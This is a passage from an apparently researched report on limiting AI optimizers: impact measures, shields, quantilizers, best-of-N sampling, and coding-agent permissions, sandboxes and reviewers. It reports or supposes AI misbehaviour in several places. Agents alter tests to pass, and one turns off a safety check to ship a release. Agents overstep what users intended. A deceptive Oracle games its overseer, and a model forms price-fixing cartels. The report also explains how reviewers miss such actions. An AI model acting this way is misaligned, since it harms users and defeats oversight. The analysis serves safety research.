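Turner tested the version with classes in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of up to 5 by 5 squares. The agents received a reward for reaching a goal quickly and no explicit penalty for breaking things. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects. With the whitelist and a reasonable amount of noise in its observations, the agent completed every level without side effects. At the highest noise levels, it failed up to ten of the 100 levels. The test shows that the penalty works when the classes are given in advance and capture what matters, but not how often this is true outside a small grid.

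Turner listed many ways the method could fail. The method doesn't penalize an agent for wiping a hard drive with a magnet, because it is still a hard drive afterward. An agent might cause damage so slowly that the method treats it as noise, or look away and treat the wreckage as a new object when it looks back. The agent might also change how it divides the world into objects. If the list forbids breaking a floor into tiles, an agent that comes to see the floor as a collection of tiles can remove them without penalty.

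He worried most about a failure he called clinginess. The method penalizes unlisted changes whoever causes them, so the agent has a reason to stop others from making them. In the extreme case, it might put everything into some kind of protected stasis and then pursue its goal.

### Whether effect lists survive a stronger search

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment that the method could help with housecleaning robots but probably not with superintelligent AI. He said many measures of impact look sensible until a system optimizes hard against them and finds clever ways to score as low-impact. He considered clinginess the most damning problem, because a safeguard should not make a well-behaved AI behave badly.

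He also argued that if the penalty covers only immediate effects, the agent has no reason to prevent all the vases from falling over after it has finished. But if the penalty covers long-term effects, the agent may try to undo the consequences of its own success. It might cure a patient of a fatal disease and then kill them, because a living patient goes on to change many things that aren't on the list. Turner replied that most safety research makes incremental progress and that he had already said he doubted the method would scale. Demski still thought robustness to scale was essential.

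Victoria Krakovna, who studies side effects at DeepMind, welcomed the directional list because it distinguishes causing irreversible damage from preventing it. She agreed that clinginess was a major problem and suggested penalizing the agent only for changes that would not have happened if it had done nothing. She also doubted that the list could include every important consequence of a large goal, such as people living longer because cancer was cured.

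Turner developed this comparison with inaction two weeks later in *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*. His version simulates what would happen with and without the agent's actions, and doesn't penalize the agent for what people freely choose to do in response. This removes the incentive to stop everyone from acting, but lets the agent avoid penalties by getting people to do the damage. Turner thought there might be a fundamental trade-off between holding the agent responsible for other people's choices and letting it act through them.

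Krakovna raised another problem. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the belt breaks it a few steps later, the method must trace the break back to the agent. But in a vase factory, the owner may want vases put on the belt. Turner explained that his simulations run indefinitely, so they would count the broken vase once, but he agreed that they require a lot of causal knowledge. In the same discussion, he worried that an intelligent agent could still optimize hard "through the allowed transitions" or exploit technicalities in how it recognizes objects. Listing effects therefore changes what is permitted but doesn't stop a search from finding the strangest permitted options.

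Turner then wrote a list of requirements, including that a plan should still count as high-impact if interrupting it would cause disaster. Juggling bombs, for example, should not count as safe just because the juggler is good. By September 2018, he had moved to a different measure, attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals, so it needs no list of object changes. Turner discussed it on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research.

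Krakovna told AXRP the same year that a measure of impact probably can't be both useful and independent of what people value. If she is right, the author of an effect list has to make value judgments, much like the author of any other allowlist.

### Asking before changing anything else

Some of these judgments can wait until an agent needs them. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of an agent's surroundings into three groups. The agent knows that it may change the free features and must not change the locked ones. It treats the unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

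In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. Two other routes involve moving a box and opening a door, and the longest one goes around the boxes but still requires opening the door. The robot doesn't know whether the user would mind any of this, and asking about everything would be tedious for the user.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm first works out which questions could matter. It plans the best route as if every unknown feature were free to change, and notes which features that route would change. It then plans again with different combinations of those features locked, until no new features appear. In the example, this leaves the carpet, two boxes and one door. The third box and another door are excluded because the robot's best route would never change them, whatever the user answered. A shortcut lets the algorithm skip 11 of the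 16 combinations of the four remaining features.

The robot then asks one question about a limited number of these features, choosing the question that minimizes its maximum regret. Regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different question, given the user's true preferences, and the maximum is over all the preferences the user might have. For instance, learning that it may move a box doesn't help the robot if it can't open the door behind the box.

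This is an efficient way to review a permitted set, because the user considers only changes that the optimizer would make. A second paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers cases where the robot starts without knowing a safe route. The robot tries to find one with as few questions as possible, or to prove that none exists.

But the 2018 method assumes that the robot has a complete model of its surroundings and a full list of their features. Turner pointed out that these are hard to provide outside toy examples. If a robot may open a door, for instance, somebody has to decide whether a slightly ajar door counts as open. His own method makes weaker assumptions and can accept an unlisted effect if the reward is large enough. He considered this an advantage, but it also means that an option with a very high score can outweigh the penalty. Zhang and colleagues'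 method forbids such an option, whatever its score, until the user approves it.

### Proving that every permitted action is safe

A designer can try to prove that a list contains no bad options instead of looking for them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A shield is a separate program that blocks unsafe actions. It can give the learner a list of safe actions at every step, or check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe.

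The main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 liters flow out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The program may learn whatever saves the most energy within these rules.

The shield doesn't let the program open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. An open valve can add up to 6 liters before the program may close it again, so from 94 liters the level could reach 100. The shield's list of permitted actions changes with the water level. A fixed allowlist that included "open the valve" would permit an overflow, and one that left it out would let the tank run dry.

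Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by treating the problem as a game in which the program chooses actions and an imaginary opponent chooses how the water flows within the stated limits. The method starts with all the states that satisfy the rules and removes any from which the opponent could force a violation. It repeats this until no more states need to be removed. The shield then permits every action certain to lead to a remaining state.

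For the tank, the game has only 602 states, but the result covers sequences of any length. The theorem that no algorithm can check every list of commands doesn't apply, because the number of states is fixed. The shield also forbids an action only if some behavior of the water within the stated limits could make that action end in a violation.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in small grid worlds, a simulated car, the tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. The shielded programs kept to their safety rules and learned at least as well as unshielded ones, often faster. Building the shields for the car, the grid worlds and the tank took at most two seconds.

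### What the proof assumes

The guarantee holds only if the model of the world is right. If the pipe actually delivers 3 liters per second, the shield still lets the program open the valve at 93 liters, and three seconds later the level could reach 102. In the game, the program wins automatically if the world does something that the model rules out, so the proof doesn't cover that case. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model their method's main downside, and argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the situation.

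Optimization can make errors in the model more harmful. If a fuller tank saves energy, the program will learn to keep the water as high as the shield allows, where a small error about the flow is most likely to cause an overflow. The proof also covers only the written rules, so a shield against overflows will still allow scalding water if no rule limits the temperature.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) reduces the dependence on a known model. Its method tries every action many times in each state of a simulator, then calculates an interval for the probability of each result. The shield sets a limit on the program's chance of breaking the safety rule and permits only choices that stay within that limit under the worst probabilities in these intervals.

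They compared this with a shield that used the best single estimate of each probability. In tests that included a version of *Pacman*, the simpler shield often missed the required level of safety when it had a small or moderate number of samples, while the robust shields met it. The robust shields were more cautious when data were scarce, and sometimes there were too few data to build one at all. With more samples, the rewards approached those of a shield with perfect information.

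Even a large sample can't prove that a rare result is impossible. If an action causes no accident in 1,000 trials, the kind of 95% interval they used still allows an accident rate of up to 0.37%. At that rate, 100 uses of the action would have a 31% chance of causing at least one accident. The method can rule out such results only on the assumption that the designers already know which ones are possible, or that no possible result is rarer than some minimum. Its guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about rare events, which are the ones people are most likely to overlook.

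### Shields for AI agents

Designers of agents built on language models usually lack both things that a shield needs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent's model of its environment is implicit, and that there is generally no way to express "the agent's reasoning is correct" as a property of a state. It recommends shields for dangers that people can specify in advance, such as irreversible tool calls and crossing permission boundaries. For other failures, such as a confident wrong answer, it suggests estimating the agent's reliability, which provides no guarantee.

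*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) assumes the missing parts: a defined set of states, a finite set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state and a fixed set of safety axioms. The guardrail rejects any action whose resulting state would violate the axioms. This works only if the axioms also exclude states from which a violation can no longer be avoided. For example, if the only axiom forbids overflow, a guardrail that checks just the next state would let the valve open at 97 liters, since the level could be at most 99 one second later. But the valve would then have to stay open for another two seconds, during which the tank could overflow.

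Other guardrails learn to predict the consequences of an agent's actions. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes several that use a language model to look ahead, which can take a lot of computation if done for every action. A learned model can handle situations that nobody wrote rules for, but its predictions are estimates. If an agent searches for high-scoring actions that the guardrail accepts, it will tend to find ones whose risk the guardrail underestimates, as in the optimizer's curse.

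*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that researchers are producing safety mechanisms for these agents faster than the theory needed to combine and certify them. Without that theory, two guardrails that each have a proof are not guaranteed to make a safe system together.

Designers also have to decide what the rules should cover. *MENTOR* (2026) compares guardrails by whether they can check the order of an agent's steps, the values it gives to tools, and the duties it has yet to fulfill. Checking duties matters because an agent can also do harm by not acting, which no list of permitted actions can prevent. In the vending machine test, for example, removing actions from Claude Opus 4.6's list could not have made it pay the refund it owed. A guardrail that tracks duties could have kept the task open until it paid.

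## Can the search be limited instead of the list?

An allowlist limits what an optimizer may choose. Another approach is to leave the list unchanged and change how the optimizer picks from it. If a harmful option on the list scores highest, a maximizer will always choose it, but a program that picks any one of many options that score well will usually choose a different one.

### Picking at random from the top

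Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a precise rule called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a way to build AI systems that don't necessarily fall into strange shortcuts. A quantilizer ranks the permitted options by score and keeps the top fraction *q*, meaning the highest-scoring options whose combined probability under the reference distribution is *q*. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under the same distribution. With a *q* of 1, it chooses the way the list's author imagined, and as *q* shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer.

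Suppose an option has a probability of *p*(*a*) under the reference distribution. If the quantilizer keeps it, its probability rises to *p*(*a*)/*q*, and otherwise it falls to zero. (An option right at the cutoff may end up in between.) No option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If *P*(*a*) is the new probability and *c*(*a*) is the harm that the option does, which is never negative, then

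sum of *P*(*a*)·*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × sum of *p*(*a*)·*c*(*a*).

Expected harm therefore rises at most 1/*q*-fold. If 0.1% of the reference distribution is harmful, the limits are as follows:

| *q* | Highest possible risk of a harmful choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 100% |

A *q* of 0.001 gives no guarantee, because harmful options could make up the entire top fraction. This is the worst case, in which every harmful option scores near the top. If the harmful options score badly, the quantilizer never picks them.

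A quantilizer can work even if nobody knows which options are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, compares the permitted set to a large heap of apples with one rotten one. Someone who takes an apple at random will very probably get a good one, even if nobody has inspected any of them. Similarly, a quantilizer only needs the typical option on its list to be safe.

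No other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher average score. Suppose a rule made some option more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If all the harm were in that option, expected harm would rise by more than a factor of 1/*q*, so a rule that offers the guarantee must respect the cap on every option. A quantilizer gets the highest average score possible under the cap by giving the best option as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

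Penalizing unusual options doesn't achieve this. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) points out that a maximizer with such a penalty still tends to settle on a single option, and nothing limits that option's hidden harm.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilizing to an agent that receives false rewards in some places. Rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent can stay wherever it likes, and the reported reward is false in at most 0.1% of places. At least 10% of places have a reported reward of 0.9 or more, at least 5% have 0.95 or more, and so on. The agent visits every place, then picks at random among those with a reported reward of at least 0.968. These make up at least 3.2% of all places, so at most 0.1/3.2, or about 3%, of them can have false rewards. The agent's average true reward is then at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94. In the worst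 case, an agent that goes wherever the reported reward is highest gets almost no true reward.

According to the same paper, random choice helps only when it is made among the right options. If many routes lead to one place with a false reward, an agent that picks at random among the highest-scoring routes will still end up there, and only its route will vary. An office would make this mistake if it treated every wording of an email as a separate, equally likely option. A thousand wordings of a message with the same private file attached would then make up a large share of its reference distribution.

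### Setting the fraction

The guarantee's value depends on the quality of the reference distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where anyone would get a trustworthy distribution and how they would estimate the harm in it. One suggestion in MIRI's summary is to weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

An office with good records could estimate both from past choices, but it would need many past choices. If 3,000 independent choices did no harm, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 0.1%, so a *q* of 0.1 would keep the risk to about 1%. To keep the same risk with a *q* of 0.01, the office would need 30,000 harmless choices. It would also have to be sure that somebody would have noticed any harm.

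Someone then has to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and options drawn from the reference distribution do 0.5 points of harm on average that the score leaves out. The top fraction *q* has an average score of 100 − 50*q*, and its hidden harm averages at most 0.5/*q*.

| *q* | Average score | Hidden harm, at most | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
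| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400 |

The best guarantee comes from a *q* of 0.1. Lowering *q* to 0.01 raises the score, which is all the owner can see, but the guarantee is then no better than copying what people do. *Embedded Agency* notes that pushing this setting further appears to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. The best *q* also depends on an estimate of the hidden harm in ordinary options, and that estimate may be wrong. If the harm averages 5 points instead of 0.5, a *q* of 0.1 guarantees only 45, the same as copying people.

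Carey shows that quantilizing is the right choice only under certain assumptions. It gives the best guarantee when an option's hidden effects can be much worse than expected but not better. If the harm from any option has a known limit, maximizing may be better. If hidden effects can be very good or very bad, only copying the reference distribution gives any guarantee. Suppose a clinic's ordinary decisions do 10 points of unrecorded harm and 12 points of unrecorded good on average, so copying them does a little good overall. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 could raise the harm to 100 points without raising the good.

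Quantilizing also gives up most of the benefit of very rare options. In DeepMind's model of human play, AlphaGo's move 37 had a probability of 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with that model as its reference distribution and a *q* of 0.01 would have played the move at most 1% of the time. *Quantilization*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

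### Many choices in a row

The guarantee weakens quickly if a program quantilizes each step of a long task separately, because a sequence of *n* steps can become up to (1/*q*)ⁿ times as likely as it was under the reference distribution. Suppose the office assistant chooses among ten actions at each of twenty steps, and all ten are equally likely under the reference distribution. With a *q* of 0.1, only the best action is left at each step, so the assistant is a maximizer. With a *q* of 0.5, it picks among the best five, and a sequence can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. The guarantee is then reassuring only if harmful sequences are far rarer than one in a million under the reference distribution.

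The million-fold figure applies to harm that comes from combinations of steps, such as reading a private file and then mailing it to a stranger. Harm from single steps grows much more slowly. If 0.1% of the actions at each step are harmful by themselves, a *q* of 0.1 keeps the risk to at most 1% per step, and therefore to at most 20% over twenty steps. (The risk under the reference distribution would be about 2%.)

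A program can instead rank complete plans and quantilize once, which keeps the cap at 1/*q* but usually gives a lower score. Suppose it chooses two numbers between 0 and 1, every pair is equally likely, and the score is their sum. With a *q* of 1/8, quantilizing each number separately means picking both at random between 0.875 and 1. The average score is 1.875, but some pairs become 64 times as likely as before. Quantilizing the pair means picking at random among pairs that add up to at least 1.5. The average score is about 1.67, and no pair becomes more than eight times as likely.

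### Accepting anything good enough

A simpler rule is satisficing, which means accepting any option that meets some standard. It sounds similar to quantilizing, but it doesn't determine which acceptable option the program will take.

Suppose someone asks an assistant for any flight under $400. The assistant calls a search tool that lists the cheapest flights first, and it books the first result because it costs less than $400. The assistant was satisficing, but because of the sort order, the traveler gets the same flight that a maximizer would have chosen, which might include two nights in an airport. If the assistant instead drew flights at random from those that people usually book and took the first one under $400, it would be a quantilizer, with *q* equal to the share of usual bookings that cost less than $400.

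So the safety of satisficing depends on the order in which options arrive. Vendors can influence that order, as the fastest businesses did in Microsoft's simulated market.

A satisficer could also hand the job to a maximizer, since a maximizer's result will easily meet the standard. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) raised this problem. One commenter replied that a satisficer would be indifferent between acceptable options and would need some way to break the tie. That is a fair objection to the word "want", but an indifferent satisficer still has no reason to avoid delegating. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if its reference distribution gives a very low probability to handing control to a maximizer. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds other agents.

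### Crossing out most of the list at random

An owner may have to rely on an optimizer with its own aims. It might return an answer that meets the stated standard but that it picked for another purpose. *How to safely use an optimizer*, an online forum post, proposes a way to get useful answers from such a system, which the post calls the Oracle.

The owner randomly rules out nearly all possible answers before the Oracle starts. There are far too many answers to list, so the owner uses a hash function, a formula that assigns each answer a random-looking number from 1 to *m*. The owner chooses the formula at random and accepts only answers numbered 1. Each answer has a 1 in *m* chance of surviving, and the owner can easily check whether the Oracle's answer did.

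Suppose a trillion answers would meet the standard and 1,000 of them are dangerous. With an *m* of 100 million, about 10,000 acceptable answers survive, but the chance that any dangerous answer survives is at most 1 in 100,000. If *m* is close to the number of acceptable answers, only about one survives, so the Oracle has no choice left. The owner then gets a random acceptable answer, as with a quantilizer. The post's author considers this a last resort and would prefer that nobody build such an Oracle.

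The method works only if dangerous answers are rare, and several commenters doubted that they are. The writer Gwern argued that insecure plans are the norm, because security takes deliberate work. In Gwern's example, an Oracle produces a sound plan for curing cancer that happens to use databases with default passwords. Strangers find the databases within hours and copy the Oracle. Nearly every plan would share this flaw, so drawing one at random wouldn't help. The author replied that ordinary security failures are easier to prevent than sabotage by a superintelligent system, and that removing the sabotage is very useful. That seems right, but it means the method protects against sabotage and not against ordinary security failures.

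Another commenter noted that the Oracle can also send a signal by refusing to answer. An owner who gets no answer may lower *m* and ask again. The post warns that a deceptive Oracle could refuse until *m* is low enough for a dangerous answer to get through. A third commenter doubted that safe answers would outnumber dangerous ones for the most ambitious tasks, but thought the technique looked very useful for less ambitious ones.

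### Keeping the best of several answers

Developers of language models already use a method with a similar guarantee. In best-of-*N* sampling, a model writes *N* answers to the same question, and the user gets the one that a reward model scores highest. An answer can be chosen only if it is in the sample, and its chance of being there is at most *N* times its chance in a single draw. The method therefore makes no answer more than *N* times as likely, so *N* corresponds to 1/*q*. If 0.1% of a model's answers are harmful, the user's chance of getting a harmful one is at most 1% with ten draws, but up to 40% with 512.

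Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a way to draw many answers without picking the ones that fool the reward model. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions are poor for answers unlike those it learned from, so the size of its error is a rough measure of how unusual an answer is. They then chose the answer with the highest value of

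score − *λ* × prediction error,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles the correction for the optimizer's curse, with the prediction error standing in for a figure on how reliable each score is.

The answers came from a Llama model with three billion parameters, small by 2026 standards. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on questions like those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics and a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best *N* and at 512 draws.

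| Method | GSM8K, best *N* → 512 | MATH-500, best *N* → 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best *N* → 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

With the reward model alone, more draws eventually made the results worse on all three tests. The penalty prevented most of this decline on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best, which suggests that using its scores there made the choices worse overall.

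In one example, the correct difference in weight between two people's laundry was 100 pounds. Of 1,000 answers, the one the reward model scored highest was a long, orderly explanation that ended with 50. The penalty moved that answer down to 996th place. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th place to first.

Yu and colleagues think the predictor flagged the laundry answer partly because the answer didn't follow the required format. An unusual format often indicates a bad answer, but the same penalty would count against a correct answer written in an original way. They argue that an earlier method, which keeps the chosen answers close to the model's usual ones overall, is too cautious for this reason. Their own penalty also depends on the predictor being less accurate on unusual answers. Larger predictors matched the reward model's activity more closely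 but were worse at detecting unusual answers, apparently because they had learned to predict the activity for those too.

The penalty is also part of a score, so a stronger search could find wrong answers that seem typical. The cap on how likely any answer can become still applies with 512 draws, but it would not apply if developers trained a model to maximize the penalized score.

### How much a designer would have to specify

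A designer could avoid limiting the search by describing the goal well enough. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much information this would take. They studied what they call consequentialist objectives, which judge only the outcome and not how the agent reached it.

Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorant agent. One knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. It is useless but harmless, so the designer keeps the value of the world as it is. The other knows the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal, and may rearrange everything to achieve it, leaving the designer with a value close to zero. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold *v* between these two values.

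Their main theorem says that an agent maximizing a proxy can stay above the threshold, on average, only if the proxy contains at least

(1/*α*) × [ *v* log₂(*v*/*b*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *b*)) ]

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here *b* is the average value that comes from pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. The number *α* measures how attainable outcomes are. It is the highest chance, averaged over the worlds the agent might be in, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome.

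The bracket roughly reflects the information needed to describe a safe outcome. The designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify about 1/*α* safe ones to make it likely that at least one is.

If *v* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. With an *α* of one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which would fit on a phone. Marklund and colleagues give far larger figures for an agent that maintains a company's software. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, so the theorem shows what the required information depends on, but not that it is out of reach for any particular system.

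The theorem also makes strong assumptions:

- The values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad says nothing about another.
- Which outcomes the agent can bring about is unrelated to how good they are.
- The agent knows its world and finds the true maximum of the proxy.
- The designer fixes the proxy in advance and never updates it.

The assumption of independence is the hardest to accept, because people easily generalize from one blackout to the next. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

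Another of their results, Goldilocks' law, concerns agents with limited ability to optimize. The agent starts from a distribution over harmless but uninformed policies (a policy is a complete plan for how to act), and a number *λ* sets how hard it optimizes. In effect, the agent multiplies each policy's probability by e^(*λ* × expected score), then rescales the results to add up to one. A small *λ* tilts the choice slightly toward higher scores, and a very large one produces a maximizer. They prove that however little information the designer can put into the proxy, there is some proxy and some *λ* with which the agent does better than the harmless starting point. This further requires only that some starting policies are sometimes better than others.

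A moderate search also does best in Gans's three-answer example. But Goldilocks' law establishes only that a good setting exists. The designer can't use it to find that setting or to predict the gain, which could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues also note that limiting an agent's capabilities limits the value it can produce. They suggest updating the objective as the agent works, through feedback and questions to the designer.

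### Do language models search hard enough for this to matter?

A language model that has only learned to predict text, and that answers once, will generally choose ordinary options even without a limit on its search, because it imitates human writing. It behaves like a quantilizer with a *q* of 1 whose reference distribution is what people write.

But developers then train models by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that this training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each choice is under the new model than under the starting model, and averages it over the new model's choices.

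Limiting the average change in options' probabilities is much weaker than limiting the change for every option. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, from its reference distribution. If 0.1% of options are harmful, it will choose a harmful one at most 1% of the time. Another model with the same divergence could choose a harmful option 43% of the time, by making the harmful options about 430 times as likely. To judge whether training has made a model risky, developers would therefore need to know how much more likely it has made particular unusual actions, which the average change can hide.

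The behavior of trained agents is suggestive but hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its simulated business runs, but people fix prices too, so it could have learned this by imitation. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters before release, and the model then no longer explicitly optimizes anything. Marklund and colleagues say some people worry that a frozen model might still act as if it were optimizing, and call for research into when frozen systems are safe.

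The program around a model can also do the optimizing. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote every candidate answer, but picking the highest-scoring of 512 answers still cut accuracy on the varied reasoning tasks to 1.7%. Coding tools can have the same effect when they let an agent retry until its work passes a test. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of solving the task, a 0.1% chance of passing because the agent altered the test, and otherwise fails. If the tool retries until an attempt passes, about 9% of the accepted results will be cheats.

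If the task is harder and an honest attempt succeeds only 0.01% of the time, 91% of accepted results are cheats. The tool is a quantilizer whose *q* is the share of attempts that pass, so *q* falls as tasks get harder, even if no one chose to lower it. A limit of ten attempts would keep the chance of accepting a cheat to about 1%, but nearly all of the hardest tasks would end without a result.

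## How should an AI agent's tool permissions be designed?

Limiting attempts restricts how long an agent can search, but most permission systems instead restrict which actions it may take. The makers of coding agents have documented their permission systems in detail, partly because an agent that can run commands on a developer's computer can do almost anything the developer can.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, controls actions with three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets the agent act without asking, an ask rule makes it wait for the user's approval, and a deny rule blocks the action. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. The software around the model enforces these rules, so an instruction in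 the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the software allows.

Many rules contain an asterisk, which stands for any text. The pattern "git log *" covers commands that show the history of a project's code, while "git *", also a single line on the list, covers everything that the version-control program git can do. Users can also add a pattern with one keystroke. When the agent asks to run a project's tests, the prompt includes an option to stop asking about every command that begins the same way.

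A user can write a deny or ask rule that matches a single argument of a built-in tool, but not an allow rule, because one safe argument doesn't make the whole call safe. Anthropic warns that patterns meant to constrain a command's arguments are "fragile" and that a deny or ask rule covers "the invocation Claude usually produces". It therefore recommends other controls for limits that must hold.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has similar rules. *Codex CLI Smart Approvals* (Vaughan, 2026) lists three possible decisions, which are allow, prompt and forbidden. If several rules match a command, the strictest one applies. Whoever writes a rule can attach examples of commands that it should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests the rule against them. This catches mistakes in the pattern, but the examples can't include commands that the writer never thought of. Codex sometimes proposes a pattern,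 and OpenAI tells users to review it carefully before accepting.

### What habit does to the "ask" rule

An ask rule works only if the person answering pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, perhaps because they read plans more closely or because plans contain more to disagree with.

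Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. They stopped about 17% of those that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose may do better.

If these figures are typical, an ask rule provides little more protection than an allow rule late in a long session. After approving 50 harmless commands, a user expects the next one to be harmless too, and the prompt for an unusual command looks the same as the others.

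Many users remove the pause as well. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter such as Python. Such a rule permits nearly as much, because an interpreter runs whatever program the agent writes. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, although deny rules still apply there, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python".

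### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, whatever command starts it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that determines what Codex is able to do and an approval policy that determines when it must ask. By default, Codex can change files only in the project's folder and a few temporary ones, and it has no network access. It also can't alter the folder that holds the project's saved history, so the recorded versions survive a bad edit to the current files.

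Claude Code's sandbox also restricts files and network connections. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that each restriction depends on the other. An agent under an attacker's control could send out private files if there were no network limits, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access if there were no file limits.

The boundary makes many actions safe enough to run without asking, so the agent interrupts the user less. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports 84% fewer permission prompts, which would turn 50 prompts into eight. That would keep a user in the early part of the session, where the testers caught 17% of dangerous commands, compared with 5% later. Even 17% is a poor rate, so fewer prompts alone don't make "ask" a dependable safeguard.

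A sandbox blocks actions that would cause harm outside its boundary, including ones nobody foresaw, but it doesn't restrict what the agent does inside. For example, it may not stop an agent from passing a test by changing the test, since that usually requires access only to the project's folder.

### Automatic reviewers

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used an automatic reviewer by default in place of most prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

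- Actions that only read, and those covered by a user's narrow allow rules, go ahead at once. The software sets aside allow rules broad enough to run any program.
- Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect and undo them.
- Everything else goes to a second AI model. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt, and then reasons carefully about whatever it flagged.

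The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and adding the careful check reduced this to 0.4%. Together they missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

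These 52 cases are close to what this report calls strange options, because the agents were trying to help and used tools they already had. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent told to "cancel my job" picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, an agent found that a safety check was blocking a software release and tried again with the check turned off. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

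Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewer. People chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

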